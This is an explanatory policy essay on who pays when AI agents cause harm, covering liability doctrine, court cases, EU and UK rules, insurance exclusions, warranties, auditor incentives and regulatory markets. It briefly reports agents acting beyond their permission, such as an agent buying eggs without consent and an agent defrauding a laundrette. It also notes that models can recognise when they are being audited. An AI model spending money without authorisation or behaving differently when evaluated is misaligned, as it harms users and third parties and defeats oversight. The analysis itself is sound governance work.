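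The judgment-proof example gives their objection some force. An agent with no assets can pay nothing. If the law required it to hold $3,000, the laundrette would still be $7,000 short, and the provider might owe nothing. Personhood could help victims only if the agent had to keep enough money in its own name, and even then a fine would have little effect unless it changed how someone trained or used the agent. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein are more favourable to the idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that sophisticated AI systems with property and contract rights would have something to lose, and so a reason to cooperate with people.

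Registration is a more modest proposal. The kind of register that Hadfield and Koh discuss for tracking agents' conduct could also link the vanished washing-machine shop to a named user and provider. The laundrette would then know whom to sue, but the register wouldn't determine which of them had to pay. Kolt also pairs liability with visibility, which means that outsiders can see which agents are operating and who is behind them. He doubts that conventional enforcement can work by itself when agents act very fast and nobody can interpret their decisions.

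### The law in December 2026

No country has a complete set of rules for harm caused by AI agents, so courts have mostly adapted older ones. The best-known decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a simple chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, in effect because the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline negligent, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

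The Air Canada decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies easily to a business that uses a more advanced agent. The tribunal didn't address whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot.

Some US courts have allowed claims against the companies that make AI systems, not only those that deploy them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that screening software discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal judge in California let him sue the software's provider directly, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was brought after the suicide of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design. Both rulings let the cases continue without deciding whether the companies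 were liable.

The Ninth Circuit, however, takes the view that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site. If other courts extend this view, a user might be liable when an agent accesses a site it shouldn't.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't itself make anyone liable, and it leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In the fraud case, neither the user nor the provider could defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone, but the provider could still argue that nobody could have expected what the agent did.

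The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company remains responsible for faults that arise from updates under its control, and can't use contract terms to escape liability to victims.

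These rules are strong, but they protect only individuals, and only against death, injury, damage to property and loss of data that they don't use professionally. A family could claim if its agent wiped its photographs, but the laundrette couldn't, because it is a business and because it lost only money.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have come closer to helping it. The proposal covered fault-based claims, including those brought by businesses, and would in some cases have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Most claims about financial loss therefore still depend on national law, which differs between member states.

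### Muse in Britain

British regulators have tried to shape providers' conduct before anyone goes to court. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In April the forum had said that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control, and that the challenges were outpacing oversight, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

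The two positions are compatible because a law can apply to a product and still be hard to enforce. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expected of firms launching such agents. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes the letter's complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators." He adds that the government has no comparable position on agents that use public services on people's behalf, where a mistake could be very serious.

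Meta launched Muse in the UK eight days later. It is free, with optional paid plans, and can shop, book travel and manage appointments. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in its first six weeks there, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). Presumably few of them negotiated their contracts.

The CMA (2026) had spent several weeks discussing the British terms with Meta, which changed them to make them fairer to consumers. In its statement on the launch, the CMA said that an agent must work as the company presents it, that users need clear information about risks, and that contracts shouldn't contain surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. It hasn't said which clauses Meta changed, and it hasn't approved the product. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta accepted more responsibility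 for Muse's mistakes or changed something else.

The CMA has leverage in such talks. Under British law, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer. Since 2025 the CMA has also been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. It expects deployers to have people review their agents regularly and to fix problems promptly, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*.

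The other regulators have made similar points about their own rules. Under a voluntary scheme, Meta will report to the ICO, the data protection regulator, on how Muse develops (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). The ICO also wants the public, not only users, to be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The FCA warned that a company whose agent gives financial advice or makes payments can't avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026).

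Consumer law protects a household more than it protects the laundrette. It can stop Meta from putting every risk on someone who asks Muse to buy a washing machine. It gives no rights to a business that Muse misleads, and it may not protect a user who runs a shop for profit, because that user may not count as a consumer.

Permission settings could also shift responsibility back to users. Meta says that Muse asks before it buys something or sends an email, and the CMA advises people to check these settings regularly. This gives users some control, but a person who approves thirty requests a week is unlikely to read them all, and each approval is evidence that any mistake was theirs. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

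### The case against heavy liability

Liability can discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones. Herbosch is particularly concerned about this for AI systems whose benefits go partly to people who don't pay for them. Suppose the shop agent also saves shoppers $50 a year through lower prices. For the user who values it at $180, the total benefit is then $230, which is more than the full cost of $200. Strict liability still raises the price to $200, so he doesn't buy, and a net benefit of $30 is lost. Negligence would work better here because he would buy at its price of $100. That price leaves out the remaining harm, which compensates for his ignoring the benefit to shoppers.

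The evidence from other industries is mixed. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation by American manufacturers, and very high costs with less. Companies facing some liability have a reason to invent safer products.

Medical implants are a more worrying example. In the late 1980s, patients began to sue over faulty jaw implants. The manufacturer went bankrupt, so many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases at great expense, and large suppliers withdrew from the market. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that innovation in implants then fell sharply. A company that rents out its AI model could likewise be sued when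 a small firm that built an agent on it runs out of money, and might respond by refusing to supply small firms.

Critics also say that heavy liability favours large companies. A legal and testing department that costs $2 million a year works out at $2 per user for a provider with a million users and $200 per user for one with 10,000. But small companies can also have an advantage if they can't pay damages in full. In the shop example, a provider that can pay in full spends $140 a shop on checks and damages under strict liability. One that can pay only $3,000 a victim skips the checks and expects to pay $60 a shop, so it can undercut its careful rival by $80. Exempting small providers from liability would widen that gap and leave their victims without compensation.

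Uncertainty about what caused a loss can hurt providers as well as victims. If courts presumed too readily that an agent was at fault, a provider would pay for frauds that its users had planned. Detailed logs of what the user asked for and what the agent did would help an honest provider defend itself. The logs would also help a victim prove a good claim, so providers may not want to keep them unless the law requires it or providers without logs lose cases.

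### Part of the market or a condition for it

If providers are liable for the harm their agents do, reckless agents cost more to supply, which raises their price. Even customers who care only about their own savings then have a reason to choose careful agents, and rival providers gain by finding cheaper ways to prevent harm. Someone who trusts markets can fairly describe this as an effect of competition.

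But the law, not competition, makes the provider pay for harm. A legislature or court decides whether the laundrette has a right to its money, what it must prove and who owes it. Even the private bargains that Coase described depend on such a decision, because people can't trade a right until they know who holds it. In that sense market discipline requires liability, and a finding that competition protects outsiders usually depends on a legal rule that is already enforced.

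Even an imperfect liability rule could turn buyers towards careful agents. In the earlier comparison of careful and reckless agents, making providers pay for a fifth of the harm would be enough. Making providers pay for small harms is difficult because no shopkeeper will sue over two wasted minutes, though the laundrette may go to court over $10,000.

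## Insurance, certification and licensing

The threat of damages makes a provider careful only if victims can prove their claims and the provider can pay them. Otherwise, others may be able to act before harm occurs. For example, insurers could charge careless providers higher premiums, or licensing authorities could keep their agents off the market.

### How a premium can reward care

Suppose the agent that runs small online shops causes an outsider a $10,000 loss in 2 per cent of shops each year, or in 1 per cent with $40 of checks. An insurer that pays these claims and adds a fifth for its own costs must charge $120 a shop to a careful provider, which runs the checks, and $240 to a careless one. If the insurer can't tell them apart and each has half the shops, it must charge both $180.

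| Yearly cost per shop | Careful provider | Careless provider |
|---|---|---|
| Premium follows risk | $40 + $120 = $160 | $240 |
| Same premium for both | $40 + $180 = $220 | $180 |

If the premium reflects risk, being careful costs a provider $80 less than being careless. If the premium is flat, the careless provider has the advantage, so the careful one may drop its checks. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A careful provider that can pay its own claims may instead drop the insurance, since going without costs it only $140. The insurer is then left with the riskiest customers, which is called adverse selection.

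Insurers can reduce moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the provider. Even with a flat premium, a provider that bears the first $4,000 of every claim recovers the cost of the checks, because 1 per cent of $4,000 is $40. This doesn't work if the provider can pay only $3,000 per victim.

Such a provider wouldn't buy insurance voluntarily, because without the checks it expects to pay $60 a shop in damages, far less than any of these premiums. If the law requires it to insure, it pays $160 with the checks or $240 without them, so it adds them. Victims also get the full $10,000.

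Some proposals would pay victims from a common fund, regardless of who was at fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) cites the American fund for vaccine injuries, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A similar fund could pay victims of AI agents quickly, but it would face the same problems as an insurer. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers might stay out to avoid subsidising the others, and those that joined might spend less on safety.

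### Ten thousand claims in one week

To set premiums by risk, an insurer needs data on losses. Distinguishing a loss rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent with reasonable confidence would require a year of data from roughly 800 shops. A provider with 10,000 users generates that much data in a month, so ordinary mistakes should become insurable fairly quickly, though the provider may change the model before the claims arrive. Insurers have almost no data for pricing the risk of rare disasters.

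Insurance also depends on most customers having no claim in any given year. If 10,000 shops each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 loss in a year, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $1 million, and very rarely more than 130. Suppose instead that a faulty update makes all 10,000 shops cheat someone in one year out of 100, and there are no losses in the other 99. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer needs $100 million on hand to pay the claims.

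If investors want 8 per cent a year for tying up money in the reserve, each shop's premium rises by about $2 when losses are independent and by about $790 when they all come at once. Before other costs, the premium is then $102 in the first case and roughly $890 in the second, for an agent that some users value at $180. An insurer that also covers storms and house fires could charge less, because one reserve can back several unrelated risks. Insurers could also cap their total payout, but victims would then not be fully compensated when the losses all came at once.

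Insurers can't spread their risk by covering more shops if the shops all run copies of the same model, because they could all fail at once. Hadfield and Koh give the "flash crash" of 2010 as a precedent for this fragility. Automated trading programs probably worsened the crash, in which about $1 trillion of market value disappeared within 15 minutes. In November 2025 an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

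### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Insurers have so far been quicker to exclude AI than to cover it. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published six optional forms excluding generative AI, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury claims arising out of generative AI, however small a part the AI played. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". That definition would include almost any agent built on a language model.

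Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched insurers' filings with state regulators and found 4,078 records of AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The search counted filings, so it doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. A lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes told Insurance Journal (2026) that she expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly in most types of policy. But she also thought some would hold back from broad exclusions, which make a policy harder to sell, or would cover AI for a higher premium.

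The defrauded laundrette suffered a purely financial loss, which general liability policies don't usually cover. A business that owed it compensation would need errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading to these policies too. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for them and for policies that protect company directors. The exclusion applies to practically any use or development of AI.

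Some older policies may still pay for losses caused by AI because they don't mention it. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber insurance might cover business interruptions caused by an AI failure. But coverage under cyber policies depends on what counts as a hack, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes how agents are forcing insurers to reconsider that definition. For example, an agent's misuse of a password its user gave it may not count as a hack.

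Specialised cover exists, but it seems to be rare. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), says most companies haven't bought any. She also says that standard cyber-security controls didn't help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. If so, insurers would lose their usual evidence that a customer is careful. Her company sells risk data to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in their needing better evidence. Trades Coverage found no stand-alone product from state-regulated insurers that would replace the cover contractors had lost.

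In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The cover excludes errors the system was already making. Another start-up, Harbor, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Constant monitoring would reduce moral hazard and produce the data insurers lack. But Harbor has raised only $10 million, enough to pay 1,000 claims of $10,000 each, so it would need larger insurers behind it to survive a faulty update that affected many clients at once.

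### Promises that careless providers can't afford

A provider can also insure its own customers by offering a warranty. The warranty can signal hidden quality because it costs a careless provider more. Michael Spence explained this kind of signal in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) using the example of education, which can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, as long as less able workers find it harder to complete.

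Return to the household that would pay $90 a year for a careful agent and at most $40 for a careless one. The careful agent costs $80 to run and the careless one $20. Suppose the careful agent makes a serious mistake for 2 per cent of households a year and the careless one for 20 per cent, and a provider promises to pay W dollars for each. The careful provider can afford the promise if

90 − 80 − 0.02W ≥ 0, so W ≤ $500

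The careless provider earns $20 by selling its agent for what it is worth. It won't copy the promise if

90 − 20 − 0.2W ≤ 20, so W ≥ $250

Any warranty between $250 and $500 therefore separates the two, and households can rely on it without understanding how either agent works.

Customers have to notice mistakes to claim on a warranty. If they notice only one in five, the warranty has to pay between $1,250 and $2,500. Payments that large would tempt some customers to invent claims, and a provider with a million users might be unable to pay them all after a bad update. Warranties suit promises that a customer can check, such as a refund if the same washing machine was cheaper elsewhere, but they do little for a promise to recommend the best machine.

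### Who pays the certifier

When customers can't check a quality of an agent themselves, a specialist can test it and publish the result. For example, an audit exposed bias in the booking system that American Airlines supplied to travel agents in the 1980s. The system listed the airline's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. Regulation followed the audit. The airline's president told Congress that it built the system to display its own flights first, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

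Certifiers have their own conflict of interest if the companies they test also pay them, as the garages that tested cars in New York did. Suppose a certifier has n clients, each worth the same to it in future fees. One submits a careless agent and will move to a more lenient certifier if it fails. Passing the agent keeps that client but creates a chance q of a scandal that drives every client away. Honesty pays if

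q × n ≥ 1, or q ≥ 1/n

A certifier with 100 clients will be honest if the chance of exposure is at least 1 per cent, but with only three clients, the chance must be at least 33 per cent. Three providers supply most AI agents, so a certifier that depended on them would have a strong reason to be lenient.

Credit ratings are the best-known precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies had many securities to rate but few large banks as clients. According to the official American inquiry into the crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 per cent of the securities it had given that rating that year.

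Auditors can be more honest when the firms they audit don't choose or pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those working under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories also polluted less. The California committee notes that Anthropic has proposed pooled funding for AI evaluators for the same reason. AI audits face a further difficulty, because a model can sometimes recognise that it is being audited.

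### Licences for agents

Licensing keeps an agent off the market until it qualifies, instead of leaving customers to use certificates to avoid bad agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need licences like those that lawyers and electricians hold. An agent that works in law, finance or critical infrastructure might first need specialised training, and it might have to stay on approved platforms, where others can monitor it.

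Occupational licences for people often raise prices by keeping competitors out, and the evidence that they improve quality is mixed. Licensing AI agents would be cheaper in one respect, because one examination could cover a million identical copies. But an examiner's mistake would also affect every copy, and the licensing body would have to decide after each substantial update whether to examine the agent again.

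### A market for regulators

A government that licenses agents also has to decide who will write and run the tests. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that neither of the usual answers works well. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and can't update them fast enough. Industry bodies have the skill, but voters never chose them to decide, for instance, how much bias in hiring is acceptable. Clark, who works at Anthropic, first proposed an alternative with Hadfield in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It has five steps:

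1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, as numbers or as principles.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, develop ways to achieve those outcomes and apply for licences.
3. The law requires AI developers, and firms that use AI, to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. They can choose which one, and switch.
4. The regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations.
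5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

For shopping agents, a government might require that no more than one recommendation in a hundred favour a paying seller's product over a better one. One licensed regulator might send disguised test shoppers, while another might connect software to the provider's commission accounts. Both would have to meet the target to keep their licences, so they would compete on cost and convenience. Hadfield and Clark mainly hope that the prospect of profit would attract investment in better oversight methods, which they think neither governments nor AI companies will supply.

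In their own detailed example, a panel of experts would license companies to test whether a model can be made to help with biological weapons, and developers would have to hire one of these companies. At first the panel would judge applicants by a broad principle, such as whether their tests justified high confidence that a model was safe. It would add more exact measures as it learned.

The obvious objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Private regulators sell to the companies they regulate, so they might help those companies cheat. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would have perhaps five or ten regulators to watch instead of 1,000 companies, and that each regulator would gain by exposing a rival regulator that cheated. They also want companies to be able to switch regulators easily, so that regulators have to compete. But developers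 could then leave a regulator because it is strict, not just because it is expensive, so the scheme depends heavily on the fifth step.

Hadfield and Clark concede that competition may fail where only two or three companies make a type of AI. If the many businesses that deploy agents were also clients, each regulator would have more clients and so more to lose from a scandal.

Hadfield and Clark also discuss two cases in which governments relied on private firms and failed to supervise them. Credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing certify much of its own work and had too little money to supervise it properly. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Hadfield and Clark conclude that oversight needs secure funding, which developers'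 fees would partly provide. They accept that their proposal can't create the political will to regulate. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed the FAA as a model for regulating AI, so the quality of the FAA's supervision matters to that proposal too.

How the government pays private regulators could matter as much as how closely it watches them. *Both eyes open* (2023) models the market as a game and finds that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies can discourage them from investing in better tests. If companies behave well while regulators are vigilant, the regulators catch nobody and earn nothing. The paper recommends paying them regularly and withholding payment when they miss something they should have caught.

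### Laws that use part of the idea

American legislators have adopted parts of this model, usually under the name "independent verification organisations". Illinois has adopted the requirement to buy oversight. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Auditors must follow generally accepted standards. Industry groups opposing a Californian bill in 2025 had argued that such standards hardly existed for AI.

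California has begun by setting rules for verifiers. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 2028 to develop criteria for designating them. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a company pay the verifier that assesses it, provided the payment terms don't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive for a verifier to favour the company, though the company can still choose another verifier next time. No company is required to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state AI law from 2029. OpenAI supported both measures, while a software trade association warned that they would add to a patchwork of state rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

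An earlier version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Haykel objected that verifiers who needed clients might end up "competing on laxity", that audits could be out of date within weeks, and that the most dangerous developers could decline to take part. The final law dropped the defence. A court can consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive.

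The closest match to Hadfield and Clark's design is a federal discussion draft from June 2026. Under it, a federal centre would license verifiers, and large developers would have to hire one for checks twice a year. Congress hasn't passed it. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that campaigns for it. The Illinois law and the federal draft concentrate on the largest developers and the most serious risks, so neither would do much to show whether a household's shopping agent takes commissions.

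### Rules in advance or damages afterwards

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares safety rules, which apply before any harm occurs, with damages paid afterward. It identifies four considerations for deciding when each works better.

| Shavell's question | Shopping agent | Agent able to cause very large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk and the cost of preventing it? | Mostly the provider, which favours liability | Provider and government each know part |
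| Could the provider pay for the harm? | Usually, which favours liability | No, which favours rules |
| Would anyone sue? | Often not, which favours rules | Perhaps, if victims can trace the harm |
| Which costs less to run? | Liability for large losses, rules for tiny ones | Rules, because there are few developers to inspect |

Whether liability or regulation works better for a shopping agent depends on the type of harm. A regulator can't know how thoroughly each household wants its agent to search, so detailed rules about searching would probably do more harm than good. Liability can deal with an agent that empties a bank account, but not with small losses that nobody notices or bothers to pursue. Haykel recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission, and few people would go to court over that. A simple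 rule that requires consent before payment, or bans secret commissions, suits such cases better.

The case for rules is much stronger when an agent could help someone cause an epidemic or shut down a power grid. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $500 billion disaster, and a precaution that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year. But a developer that can pay at most $50 billion would save only $25 million a year in expected damages, so it would lose money by taking the precaution even if courts worked perfectly. Insurance wouldn't solve this, because no insurer could cover the remaining $450 billion. The government may also know things the developer doesn't, such as which weapons terrorists are trying to build.

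Shavell thought a society could use both rules and liability. A rule sets a minimum that may be too low for some developers, and liability gives those developers a reason to exceed it. That reason disappears if following the rule protects a developer from being sued, which supports the way SB 813 treats audits. The United States combines the two for nuclear power. A regulator licenses each reactor, operators must carry private insurance, and all of them contribute, up to a legal limit, if an accident costs more than the insurance pays. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others. Only a handful of large developers could contribute to a similar pool for AI.
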